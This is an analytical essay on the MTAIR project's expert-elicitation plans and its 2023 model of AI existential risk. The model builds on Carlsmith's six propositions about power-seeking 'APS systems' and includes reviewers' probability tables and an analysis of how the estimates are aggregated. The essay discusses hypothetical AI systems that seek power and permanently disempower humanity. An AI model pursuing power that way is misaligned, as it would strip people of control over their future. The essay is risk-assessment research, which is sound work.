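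Even a well-analysed card sort would need more work before it could inform the model. Two cards may be in the same pile because one causes the other, one is an example of the other, or they are rival explanations. Before asking for a probability, the modeller would have to find out which, decide whether to represent the relationship with an arrow, and write a question that experts on both sides of the dispute could answer.

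### Whether it would be informative

The team wasn't sure the effort would be worthwhile. It thought the conceptual model might be more valuable than the numbers, but also that the conceptual elicitations might fail to give a useful understanding of the field. It called this a critical question and hoped to resolve it with feedback from team members, outside advisers and the decision-makers in effective altruism and longtermism it wanted to inform.

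Such feedback would show whether people found the results useful, but they could find a map of experts' ideas useful even if it misrepresented those ideas. A more direct test would have been to rewrite a few disputed nodes after some pile sorts, then ask new experts to explain the old and new versions in their own words. If their explanations of the new versions were no more alike than those of the old ones, the sorts hadn't clarified the questions.

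The team hoped to run the elicitations if the feedback was positive, and had approached some potential collaborators. There is no public record of it using the pile sort with outside experts. The team had also said it was writing a paper on where past elicitations had succeeded or failed, but the paper doesn't seem to have come out. Team members also don't appear to have published a verdict on whether the pile sort was workable, and the abstract of *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* doesn't mention the task.

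In *A Model Based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, the post on the smaller 2023 model, some team members called combining several sources of expert knowledge "a ripe area for further research". Their model used six propositions from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about "APS systems", meaning AI with advanced capabilities, the ability to plan and strategic awareness.

In a comment on the 2023 post, a team member described a workshop about the model with fellows of PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety. The workshop was a discussion, not a formal elicitation, but it revealed the kind of problem the 2021 post had warned about. Several participants wanted to split the proposition that alignment is hard into two questions: how likely someone is to build a misaligned APS system, and how difficult it is to build an aligned one.

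If 20 projects each independently had a 10% chance of building a misaligned system, the chance that at least one of them did so would be 88%. An expert could therefore answer 10% or 88% while holding the same beliefs, depending on whether they took the question to be about a single project or about any of the 20. Reviewers had put probabilities on Carlsmith's propositions before this workshop.

The participants also agreed that "advanced capabilities" was too vague, and suggested replacing it with skills that are easier to measure, such as hacking, economic manipulation and spreading propaganda. But they disagreed about which capabilities mattered most, and clearer wording would not have resolved that.

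An example then came up in the comments, where the team member wrote that people understood and forecast APS systems less well than AGI. Another commenter disagreed, partly because "AGI" was so poorly defined. The team member replied that they had meant the specific definition used in certain public forecasts, and agreed that the word itself refers only to generality.

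## Which experts to ask and how to record their answers

The MTAIR team thought the right experts would differ from node to node. For disputes about what a term means, it wanted AI safety researchers and people in closely related areas. For other nodes, it might need machine-learning researchers, cognitive scientists or evolutionary biologists. It also expected to put many questions to more than one group, in case answers differed by field.

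The choice also depends on what experts are good at. Some may be good at prediction, while others may be better at working out which considerations matter and could leave the predictions to generalist forecasters, who forecast on many subjects and track their accuracy. The team saw good reasons to think that generalists are better calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen closer to 70% of the time. It left the question open because it wasn't yet collecting probabilities.

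The drawback of matching every node to a specialist is that no one expert answers the questions for the whole diagram. In the earlier takeoff example, averaging two experts' answers at each node gave 25%, although each expert's own estimate was 9%, because the one who thought a fast takeoff likely also thought it would be fairly safe. The modeller can't see this link between answers unless at least a few people answer both questions.

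### Specialists and generalists

A 2022 tournament about threats to humanity later partly tested the team's hope for generalist forecasters. Its 169 participants were domain experts and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good forecasting records). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. The two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing one group over the other.

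Domain experts predicted AI progress better than superforecasters did. Across four measures, the experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to what actually happened, and the superforecasters gave 9.7%. One of the four was a gold-medal performance by an AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, to which the experts gave 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. This is weak evidence that experts will do better on other AI questions, because there were only four measures and the same advances in language models probably drove progress on all of them, but it is still a reason not to have generalists estimate all of MTAIR's nodes.

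The groups were much further apart on the long-term questions. The median superforecaster in the tournament gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 3%. A modeller who recruits only AI experts therefore gets an answer about eight times higher than one who recruits only superforecasters. Modellers can't use track records to choose between the groups, because the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on long-term risk.

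Getting the two sides to talk may not resolve their disagreement either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 generalists and domain experts, some concerned about AI risk and some sceptical, discussed why they disagreed, but the concerned and sceptical participants ended almost as far apart as they began.

The MTAIR team was interested in combining specialists and forecasters so that each group did what it was best at. In one later attempt at this, researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions whose answers ought to change people's minds about AI risk. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their forecast of extinction by 2100. The questions due to resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting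 platforms. "Informative" means that the forecasters expected the answers to move their estimates, which doesn't show that the estimates would become more accurate. A similar division of labour would still suit MTAIR, with specialists deciding which nodes belong in the diagram and forecasters supplying many of the probabilities.

### Scarce time, prior concern and extra weight

The experts the team most wanted were often the leaders of their fields, whose time is the most valuable. A questionnaire that takes a week or more will mostly attract people who have that much free time. The team could instead ask the leaders to spend an hour on the structure of the diagram and get most of the numbers from other people.

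The team thought asking the leaders was worth the effort because it saw a dramatic difference in knowledge and perspective between them and researchers doing what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called "normal science", routine work within an accepted framework. It hoped its new elicitation methods, such as the pile sort, would help it give the right weight to the structure that emerged from the leaders' answers.

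Giving one expert extra weight can change the combined estimate a lot. Suppose a leading researcher puts the risk of catastrophe at 40% and four others put it at 5%. With equal weights, the average is 12%. If the leading researcher gets half of the total weight, it is 22.5%. That weighting makes sense only if you believe the leading researcher is better at estimating this risk, not just at having ideas. The team asked whether expert judgment is valuable for prediction or only for qualitative information.

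MTAIR also had reason to be careful with such weights because it drew many of its nodes from the writings of a few prominent people, including Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano. They had already influenced which questions were in the diagram, so giving their answers extra weight would let them influence the result twice.

Some elicitation methods test experts on questions with known answers and weight the experts by their scores instead of judging their reputations. This works best when the test questions resemble the real ones. Good test questions are easy to write for a node about next year's chip prices, but nobody knows which ones would be relevant to a node about whether a project could take over the world.

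Experts' prior concern about AI is harder to deal with. Many people go into AI safety because they think AI is dangerous, and the team wanted to ask these people in particular about disputed concepts. Their answers could be too pessimistic even if they understood every question. But concern about AI doesn't necessarily make someone a bad forecaster. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes its typical respondent, with some simplification, as a junior AI professional who expects HLMI by 2040 and thinks it might have horrible consequences. This group's median forecasts were mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research and development.

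That is reassuring for nodes about near-term capabilities, but it doesn't test whether the same people overestimate the chance of catastrophe, where you'd expect their concern to matter most. A modeller could at least ask respondents how worried they were before they studied the subject, and publish the answers of worried and unworried people separately.

### Who gave the team feedback

Much of this remained a plan. The 2021 posts don't list experts to invite or give a target number for any group. The team based the model's structure mainly on a literature review and its own members' understanding, along with what it called considerable feedback from outside researchers.

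The first post thanks eight people by name for feedback and discussion on the project:

- Helen Toner, who works on AI policy
- Rohin Shah, the alignment researcher who co-wrote the 2019 map
- Ben Garfinkel, who had written sceptically about some of the classic arguments for AI risk
- Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting
- Danny Hernandez, who had studied trends in AI's use of computing power
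- Ashley Llorens, I-Jeng Wang and Jim Scouras, who had all worked at APL, the project's first funder

Several others asked the team not to name them. Shah also commented on the posts, as did Neel Nanda, Adam Shimi, Edo Arad and Ozzie Gooen. A few more people gave feedback on single posts.

The eight readers were well informed and didn't all hold the same views, but half had a connection to the funder or to the earlier map. None was known mainly as an evolutionary biologist or a cognitive scientist, although the team had named both as possible experts. The acknowledgments don't record which nodes each person looked at or whether they agreed with the finished version.

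The other source was public comments, which Manheim counted as a form of expert engagement. The team asked readers to point out views the model couldn't represent, missing uncertainties and confusing explanations. It also asked about nodes that seemed too obvious to be cruxes, since other people might dispute them. The eight posts have 26 comments, some of them from team members, according to the series page on the Alignment Forum, a site for discussing AI alignment. All but one were on the posts about analogies, paths to HLMI and safety research. The posts on learned optimization and on catastrophes had no comments there, although their nodes are among the closest to the final result. A few more people commented on LessWrong, a related forum.

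Feedback like this can partly replace a formal elicitation by helping to check the structure of the diagram, as the comments on the analogies module did. A formal round might not have done that any better, since a reader who spots a bad node can say so.

Reader feedback can't replace the later steps, because it doesn't collect many people's answers to the same question. If one reader objects to a node and a hundred say nothing, the hundred may agree, not care, or not have read that far. The exchange about Moore's law had a similar problem, since the reply was a guess about what other people believed. A survey of even 20 forecasters could have given a rough idea of how common that view was.

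Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, point out that the design of an elicitation affects the quality of the data, how engaged the experts are and how well the organisers can defend the results. MTAIR's feedback makes the diagram easier to defend because informed outsiders had a chance to object to it, but the feedback doesn't support any probability that someone later enters.

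### "It depends" as an answer

For the quantitative stage, the team planned to ask each expert either for a best guess and their confidence in it, or for a full distribution over possible outcomes. A distribution is more natural for a quantity. For example, an expert could say that the compute a dollar buys will most likely grow by 25% a year, with a 90% chance that growth is between 5% and 50%.

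Experts often want to add a condition to their answers. In the team's example, an expert gives one distribution for the rate of hardware progress if AI speeds up the economy before HLMI arrives, and another if it doesn't. The team preferred to use such answers to improve the model's structure as well as its numbers, rather than just average the two distributions.

Doing so takes three steps:

1. Add a yes-or-no node, "AI speeds up economic growth before HLMI", and ask how likely it is.
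2. Draw an arrow from it to the rate of hardware progress.
3. Replace the single distribution for hardware with two, one for yes and one for no.

A hypothetical example shows why the extra work can be worthwhile. Suppose the expert gives the new node a 25% chance of "yes", and compute per dollar grows by 40% a year if the answer is yes and 20% a year if it is no. Over ten years, compute per dollar would grow by a factor of about 29 if the answer is yes and about 6 if it is no.

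The new node should probably have a second arrow, to the budget of an HLMI project, because budgets in the model grow with the world economy. Suppose the economy and the budget both grow by 10% a year in the fast case and 3% in the slow one. Over ten years, the budget then grows about 2.6-fold in the fast case and 1.3-fold in the slow one, and the compute a project can buy rises about 75-fold and 8-fold, respectively.

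If HLMI needs 50 times today's compute, the expert's answers imply a 25% chance that a project can afford it in ten years. Without the new node, the software would draw the hardware and budget figures independently and reach 50 times today's compute only when both were high, which has a chance of $0.25 \times 0.25$, or about 6%. The node makes the outcome four times as likely because the two quantities now rise together, while the expert's beliefs about each one stay the same.

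Adding the new node creates two complications. The first is that better hardware makes it more likely that AI will speed up the economy, but an arrow from hardware back to the new node would create a loop, which the model doesn't allow. The modeller could avoid the loop by splitting the nodes by period, so that hardware in 2025 affects growth by 2030, which affects hardware in 2035. The second is that everyone who has already answered the hardware question has to answer it again, once for each case. If the other nine experts in a group of ten think growth hardly matters, the modeller may reasonably keep the new node only in a separate version of the model.

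### Combining the answers

The team planned to let users calculate results from a weighted average of all the experts' opinions, from a selected subset of experts, or from particular claims about the structure or the numbers.

Using a selected subset of experts shows which results depend on whose answers go into the model. Someone could run the model with only the machine-learning researchers' answers, then with only the safety researchers', and see which nodes account for the difference. An overall average implicitly weights each group by how many of its members took part. For example, the extinction forecasts in the 2022 tournament came from 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts. Giving the two groups' medians equal weight produces an estimate of about 1.7%, while weighting them by group size produces 1.0%.

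### How sure is an expert of a probability?

An expert might say there is a 30% chance that HLMI will contain a mesa-optimizer, but add that they aren't at all confident in that number. The team listed several ways to record this lack of confidence, including the following three.

A **second-order probability** is a distribution over the probability itself. For example, an expert might think 10% and 50% are equally likely to be the right figure. The average is 30%, so for this node alone the result is the same as if the expert had been sure of 30%.

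**Imprecise probabilities** give only a range, here 10% to 50%, without treating any figure in it as more likely than another. If a mesa-optimizer would lead to catastrophe one time in five, the risk from this route is between 2% and 10%. The range reflects how little the expert knows, but a funder who acts on any risk above 5% can't tell from it whether to act, and needs an extra rule, such as preparing for the worst case.

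**Dempster-Shafer theory** lets the expert leave part of the evidence uncommitted. The expert might say that 10% of the weight of evidence supports yes, 50% supports no, and 40% doesn't favour either. Support for yes then ranges from 10% to 50%. The theory also has a rule for combining independent sources. If a second expert gives the same answer, the rule shrinks the uncommitted part from 40% to about 18%, and the range becomes 10% to 28%. That makes sense if the two experts have separate evidence, but if they have read the same papers, the rule greatly overstates how much they know.

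The team hadn't settled on an approach but expected that the model would have to use distributions over probabilities, for simplicity and to support decisions. The smaller 2023 model also used such distributions, which its makers fitted to existing estimates.

With second-order probabilities, an expert's lack of confidence matters when the same unknown probability applies more than once. Suppose two projects each build an HLMI, and the chance of a mesa-optimizer is the same for both. If that chance is definitely 30% and the projects are otherwise independent, the probability that both contain one is 9%. If the chance is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, the probability is 13%, the average of 1% and 25%. A modeller should therefore ask what the expert is unsure about. If it is how training works in general, the model should draw one probability per run and apply it to both projects. If it is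 the details of each project, the model should draw a separate probability for each.

### Putting a number on doubts about the model

The team also planned to include what it called meta-uncertainties, which a rational decision-maker should take into account when using the model but which don't correspond to any specific question in it. For example, if long-term forecasting is very unreliable, all the model's conclusions should be less certain. Including these would have been unusual. In 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* still found that studies of catastrophic AI risk usually dealt with uncertainty implicitly, by discussing it or describing several scenarios.

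The left column of the table lists the team's examples. The team didn't publish questions for eliciting them, so the questions in the right column are only suggestions.

| Source of doubt in the 2021 plan | Something an expert could be able to answer |
|---|---|
| Reliability of long-term forecasting | How often have forecasts made decades ahead been right? |
| Reliability of expert elicitation in general, and of the team's own | How did these experts do on test questions with known answers? |
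| Structure of the model | How likely is a particular rival diagram to be better? |
| Choice of reference classes | Which other lists of past developments are equally reasonable? |
| Cognitive biases | How much do answers change when the wording does? |
| Unknown unknowns | How likely is a catastrophe by a route missing from the diagram? |

Most of these are easier to test than to elicit. A modeller can rerun the calculation with a different reference class and see how much the forecast changes, or ask half of the experts a question worded in terms of safety and the other half the same question worded in terms of danger. An expert who only says "I'm 60% confident in this model" gives the modeller very little information.

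The trouble with the 60% is that it doesn't specify what to believe if the model is wrong. Suppose the model gives a 20% risk of catastrophe. If your estimate without it would be 2%, you should end up at

$$0.6 \times 0.20 + 0.4 \times 0.02 = 12.8\%.$$

If your estimate without the model would be 50%, the same calculation gives 32%. Having less confidence in the model can therefore raise the risk estimate as well as lower it, so the modeller has to ask for the fallback estimate too.

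The table's question about unknown unknowns has a usable answer, even though it sounds like the hardest case. If the routes in the diagram add up to a 10% risk, and an expert thinks there is a 5% chance of catastrophe by some other route when none of those happens, the total is 14.5%. Leaving the question out would amount to answering 0%. The 5% is a guess, but an expert could compare it with how often earlier risk assessments in other fields missed the cause of an accident.

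The doubts also overlap. Cognitive biases are one reason elicitation is unreliable, and a badly chosen reference class is one way for the structure to be wrong. An expert who gave each of the six rows 90% reliability, and multiplied them as if they were independent, would trust the model only 53%. Many experts will also have allowed for some of these doubts already. If an expert lowered an estimate from 40% to 25% because long-term forecasts tend to be wrong, the modeller shouldn't lower it again for the same reason. To prevent this, the modeller would have to ask experts which doubts they had already allowed for in their original answers.

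## The 2023 model filled with existing expert estimates

Unlike the 2021 diagram, MTAIR's 2023 model contains expert estimates, though the project didn't collect them itself. Sammy Martin and Aryeh Englander of the MTAIR team built the model with Lonnie Chrisman, Lumina's chief technology officer, and presented it in August 2023 in *A Model Based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. It is much smaller than the 2021 diagram, with about 150 objects, and runs in a web browser, where anyone can replace the experts' numbers with their own.

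The model covers one route to catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power and people lose control of them. Its structure comes from a report Joe Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy, and its expert estimates come from people Open Philanthropy asked to review that report.

### Carlsmith's six propositions

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divided the route into six propositions about the period up to 2070, each assuming that the earlier ones are true. The propositions concern "APS systems". These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans using a model of the world, and that model represents reasonably accurately what they could do with power over people.

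| Short name | Proposition | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% |
| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% |
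| Disempowerment | The power-seeking grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% |
| Catastrophe | This loss of power is an existential catastrophe. | 95% |

Because each probability is conditional on the earlier propositions, multiplying them gives the chance that all six are true:

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 5\%.$$

Carlsmith raised the total to over 10% in May 2022. The 2021 estimate of 5% was already unstable, moving between about 1% and 10% depending on Carlsmith's mood and which considerations came to mind. Using low estimates at every step gave about 1%, and using high ones gave about 40%.

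Carlsmith also described how a chain of this kind can mislead. People may not fully imagine that the earlier propositions have come true, so they treat the steps as less connected than they are. They may hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so each extra step lowers the total. And the conclusion can be true even when a proposition is false, for instance if someone builds APS systems out of scientific curiosity although the incentives are weak. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. This is weak reassurance, because Carlsmith was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six steps.

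The 2023 modellers summarised the argument as seven conditions instead of six, splitting "high-impact failures" into whether anyone deploys misaligned systems and whether those systems could cause a large catastrophe. The model still takes six probabilities, so a user who works from the summary has to merge these two conditions.

### Twelve reviewers

Open Philanthropy sent reviewers the draft report with a written questionnaire and told them short answers were fine. The 2023 post dates the reviews to August 2022, which seems a year too late for most of them, since Leopold Aschenbrenner's completed form, *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), is dated 10 August 2021. Carlsmith published the first reviews in December 2021 in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), and added Eli Lifland's in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023. The model came out a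 month later and may not include Levinstein's review.

The reviewers came from a mix of fields, although the 2023 post calls them AI safety researchers. Several were academic philosophers, one anonymous reviewer was a software engineer on an AI research team, and another was an academic computer scientist. Two of the twelve, Ben Garfinkel and Daniel Kokotajlo, had also given MTAIR feedback on its large diagram. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public in the same form.

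These answers are in Carlsmith's summary of the reviews. The last column is each reviewer's own overall probability of catastrophe by 2070, which some reviewers gave separately from the six steps.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
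| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Soares | 85% | – | – | – | – | – | over 77% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
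| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99% | 50% | – | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | under 0.001% |

The modellers attribute the missing values to reviewers who were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing up the problem. In the clearest case, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered the question about timelines but replaced the other five questions with two. He gave 95% for something like alignment difficulty and 95% for catastrophe if misaligned systems are deployed.

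If a reviewer leaves any step blank, the software can't multiply the steps and returns no result for that reviewer. Leaving out Soares, the most pessimistic of the twelve, lowers the average overall estimate from about 17% to about 11%. So a model that leaves out people who reject its structure can also leave out one end of the range of opinion.

The breakdown makes it easy to update one part of an old estimate. David Wallace gave only a 10% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, which looks much too low after the progress of the last few years. Replacing it with 100% and keeping Wallace's other answers raises the overall estimate from about 2% to 17%. The same change raises Carlsmith's original estimate only from 5% to 8%. Wallace might want to change the other answers too, since early arrival leaves less time for safety research, but you would know which questions to ask.

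### What the 9.15% measures

*A Model Based Approach to AI Existential Risk* gives 9.15% as the median probability of catastrophe among the reviewers. The median of their twelve overall estimates is under 3%, and only four reviewers gave an overall figure above 9%, so the 9.15% figure doesn't mean that half of them put the risk higher than that.

The software most likely found the median answer to each question and then multiplied the six medians. The model's menu has an option for the median of all reviewers, which calculates a separate median for each question. Nine reviewers answered all six questions. For these nine, multiplying each reviewer's answers together and taking the median of the products gives 3.5%, whereas multiplying the six medians gives 9.6%, close to the published figure.

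The result of this second calculation may not match any reviewer's view. Thorstad gives a low answer for incentives, Anonymous 1 for high-impact failures and Aschenbrenner for disempowerment. Each has a low total because of one or more low answers, but these fall on different questions, so taking the median for every question removes most of them. The result is the total that a reviewer with no strong doubts about any step would give.

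The error can also go the other way. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes how the forecasting company Good Judgment gave nearly the same questionnaire to 21 superforecasters. Their final median answers for the six propositions were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to about 0.2%, but their median probability that all six were true was 1%, about five times as high.

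Some reviewers also had overall estimates that didn't match the product of their steps. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but Kokotajlo gave an overall estimate of 65% and worried that chaining many steps biases the result. Garfinkel's answers multiply to 0.4%, which Garfinkel found surprisingly small and would have guessed was a couple of percent. These gaps could mean that the steps made the estimates too low, or that the direct estimates included other routes to catastrophe. An interviewer could have found out by showing reviewers the product of their answers and asking which number they wanted to change.

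### Fitting a distribution to the reviewers

The modellers thought that no single figure could represent such a wide range of opinions, so they also fitted a distribution to the reviewers' answers to each question. They called this "meta-uncertainty". The term mostly means a distribution over probabilities here, whereas in the 2021 plan it covered doubts about the whole model.

The fit uses the logit of each probability, which is the natural logarithm of its odds:

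$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, 80% has a logit of about 1.4, and 0.1% has a logit of about −6.9. The software centres a normal distribution on the logit of the median answer and gives it the same variance as the reviewers' logits. It then draws values from this distribution and converts them back into probabilities. These probabilities follow a logit-normal distribution, which can be very wide but never extends below 0 or above 1.

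With so few reviewers, one extreme answer can determine most of the fitted distribution's width. For alignment difficulty, the logits of the nine reviewers with complete answers have a standard deviation of about 2.6, which would fall to about 1.0 without Thorstad's 0.1%. Around a median of 65%, the middle two-thirds of opinion would lie between about 12% and 96% with the larger standard deviation, and between about 40% and 84% with the smaller one. Nine or ten people are too few to show whether Thorstad is a rare exception or represents a large group that Open Philanthropy happened not to ask.

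The modellers showed two views of the resulting distribution for catastrophe:

| View | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exceedance plot | Median of all reviewers, with the reviewers' spread | About 10% of experts above 17%, and about 5% above 27% |
| Cumulative plot | Median of the selected reviewers, with the reviewers' spread | Half of experts below 1%, and 10% above 15% |

The description of the cumulative plot doesn't list the selected reviewers, so the settings don't show why the top tenth begins at 17% in one view and 15% in the other.

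### Why more spread lowers the median

Users can also start from one person's six estimates and gradually add spread. With Carlsmith's original numbers, the median probability of catastrophe falls from 5% to about 0.75% as the spread increases. An earlier essay by the forum writer Froolow added uncertainty to the same six steps and concluded that the risk was lower than people thought. The 2023 post explains why knowing less about AI doesn't make the world safer.

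Suppose a catastrophe requires two things to happen, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. If the two are independent, there are four equally likely combinations:

| First probability | Second probability | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The mean of the products is 0.25, which equals the product of the average probabilities (0.5 × 0.5), but the median is only 0.09. If either probability is low, the product is low too, because the other can't be above 1. Most combinations therefore fall below the mean, and a few high ones raise it.

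Someone who believed the table would put the probability of catastrophe at the mean, 25%, regardless of the spread. The spread is still useful for deciding what to study, since finding out which row applies could move the estimate to 1% or 81%.

The mean product in the MTAIR model falls slightly as spread increases because the software keeps each input's median fixed. Widening a logit-normal distribution around a fixed median pulls its mean towards 50%, which lowers the means for Carlsmith's four answers above 50% and raises them for the two at 40%. With unlimited spread, every input would be almost 0 or almost 1 with equal chance, and the mean product would be about 1.6%. Fixing the inputs' means instead would remove the effect.

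Some questions do depend on the spread. The modellers compared their result with a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we haven't detected any alien civilisations. It uses the Drake equation, which multiplies several very uncertain factors to estimate how many detectable civilisations exist in our galaxy. If there were equally likely to be 1,000 other civilisations or none, the average would be 500, but the chance that we are alone would be 50%. Sandberg and colleagues wanted the chance that the number is below one, which more spread can greatly increase. The answer to the AI question is a probability averaged over everything you are unsure of, so the same argument doesn't lower it.

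### When one expert's answers come apart

The mean stays the same only if the inputs are independent. For any two uncertain quantities,

$$E[xy] = E[x]\,E[y] + \text{cov}(x,y),$$

where $E$ means the average and the covariance is positive if the two tend to be high together. In the two-factor example, suppose that both probabilities are always 0.1 or always 0.9. The product is then 0.01 or 0.81, and the mean is 0.41 instead of 0.25.

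The modellers acknowledged that the covariances in their model were probably not zero, but they didn't represent them. The software draws a new probability for each question without regard to the others, so one simulated expert can have Kokotajlo's view of disempowerment, Thorstad's view of alignment and Wallace's timelines. This problem is separate from whether the six events depend on each other, which the conditional questions are meant to handle.

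If you take the nine reviewers with complete responses, average their answers to each question, and multiply the six averages, you get 5.6%. If you instead multiply each reviewer's answers and then average the nine products, you get 11.2%. Kokotajlo and Lifland account for most of the second figure because they gave high answers to nearly every question. The fact that the same people gave those high answers is lost in the first calculation.

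Breaking up the answers also distorts the curves, so the plots shouldn't be read as a survey of what experts believe. In the exceedance plot, about 5% of simulated experts put the risk above 27%, but three of the twelve reviewers did. In the cumulative plot, half of simulated experts put it below 1%, compared with four of the twelve reviewers. Drawing each answer independently can produce both errors. A simulated expert needs six high answers to be very pessimistic, while Thorstad's two tiny answers can each make a different simulated expert optimistic. The shape of the fitted curves probably contributes too, and twelve people are too few to give reliable shares.

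The software keeps each person's answers together when a user views the reviewers one at a time, so the simplest solution is to calculate a result for each reviewer and then combine the results. To simulate a larger group, a modeller could draw complete sets of answers or estimate the correlations between questions, but nine complete sets provide little evidence about 15 pairwise correlations. The problem would be much worse for a model the size of MTAIR's original diagram unless many experts answered most of its questions.

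### Does catastrophe or survival need everything to line up?

Carlsmith's model is conjunctive, meaning that a catastrophe requires every step to happen. Soares thought survival should be the conjunctive outcome. On this view, many groups are working on advanced AI and any of them could cause a disaster. To prevent a disaster, somebody would have to build an aligned system and then quickly use it to end the danger from the other groups.

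Switching the structure reverses the effect of uncertainty on the median, so adding uncertainty makes the median world look more dangerous. Suppose survival requires two successes, each with a probability equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The mean chance of survival is 25% and the median is 9%, so the mean risk is 75% and the median risk is 91%.

Rewording a question doesn't by itself change the result. If you replace "there will be strong incentives to build APS systems" with "there won't be strong incentives" and change 80% to 20%, the total stays the same. The result changes when the modeller makes a different assumption about which combinations of events are enough for disaster. The wording might still affect people's answers, so Carlsmith tried a version phrased in terms of avoiding catastrophe, but adjusted the probabilities to agree with the original.

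The case against Soares's structure is that humanity has usually survived dangers without a complete plan. Nobody had one for nuclear weapons, and a 1950 model that required one would have been too pessimistic. A list of necessary successes leaves out the partial successes that people improvise when a threat becomes obvious. Which structure is better therefore depends on how fast AI advances and whether society could correct its mistakes, both of which are disputed nodes in the large MTAIR diagram.

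The modellers thought that people should be uncertain about the structure and ideally compare one model of each type. They also suggested a compromise with three steps: when AGI arrives, how hard alignment is, and how likely a takeover is if the system is misaligned. This wouldn't require an expert to specify one path to takeover. But the 2023 model has only Carlsmith's version, so it can't show how much the choice of structure matters.

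Connected steps are a problem for both structures. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, discusses a model in which several layers of protection stand between humanity and destruction, and argues that for someone with no reason to favour one answer over another, the relationships between the layers make destruction more likely than it first appears. For example, four independent layers that each have a 50% chance of failing will all fail about 6% of the time. If one weakness makes them all fail together, they will all fail 50% of the time.

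### Weighing the model against other arguments

The modellers didn't want the final estimate to depend only on Carlsmith's argument. They added "outside view" considerations, which compare that argument with broader classes of events or predictions:

- **A second species:** humans gained power over other animals through intelligence, so more intelligent machines might gain power over humans.
- **Arguments about existential risk:** past predictions of catastrophe have often been wrong, partly because they underestimated how people would respond to warnings.
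- **The most important century:** it would be surprising if we happened to live at a turning point in history, although today's unusually fast economic growth makes this less surprising.
- **Futurism:** forecasts that rely on abstract reasoning, without regular feedback from events, may be unreliable.
- **Transformative technology:** people have often overestimated how much a new technology would change society, including AI.

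The model groups these items into two simple approaches, and users enter one "credence" for each, where 0 means that the considerations imply no risk and 1 means that they imply certain catastrophe. Users also set the relative weights of the two approaches and of the individual reviewers. A final weight determines how much Carlsmith's argument counts compared with the outside view, whose weight is fixed at 1.

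Suppose Carlsmith's argument gives a user 9% and the outside view gives 1%. If the software takes a simple weighted average, weighting Carlsmith's argument three times as heavily as the outside view gives a final estimate of 7%, and weighting them equally gives 5%. A user can therefore change the answer a lot by choosing a weight for which there is hardly any evidence. But the disagreement is visible, so two users can check whether they differ about the argument itself or about how far to trust arguments of that kind.

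The credence scale suits some of these considerations better than others. The comparison with a second species is an argument that AI is dangerous, so a user can ask how much risk it implies. The poor record of futurism is a reason to trust Carlsmith's estimate less, but it doesn't imply any particular risk, so the user also needs a fallback estimate.

Users might also count the same doubts twice, because Carlsmith had already tried to account for the general unreliability of detailed visions of the future when he chose the original six probabilities.

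### What the PIBBSS fellows found hard to answer

The modellers invited readers to enter their own estimates, which requires understanding the six questions. The workshop with PIBBSS fellows showed that this isn't easy. The team member's summary of the workshop describes where people saw problems, but it doesn't give the number of participants or include any estimates, so readers can't tell from it how much those problems would change the numbers.

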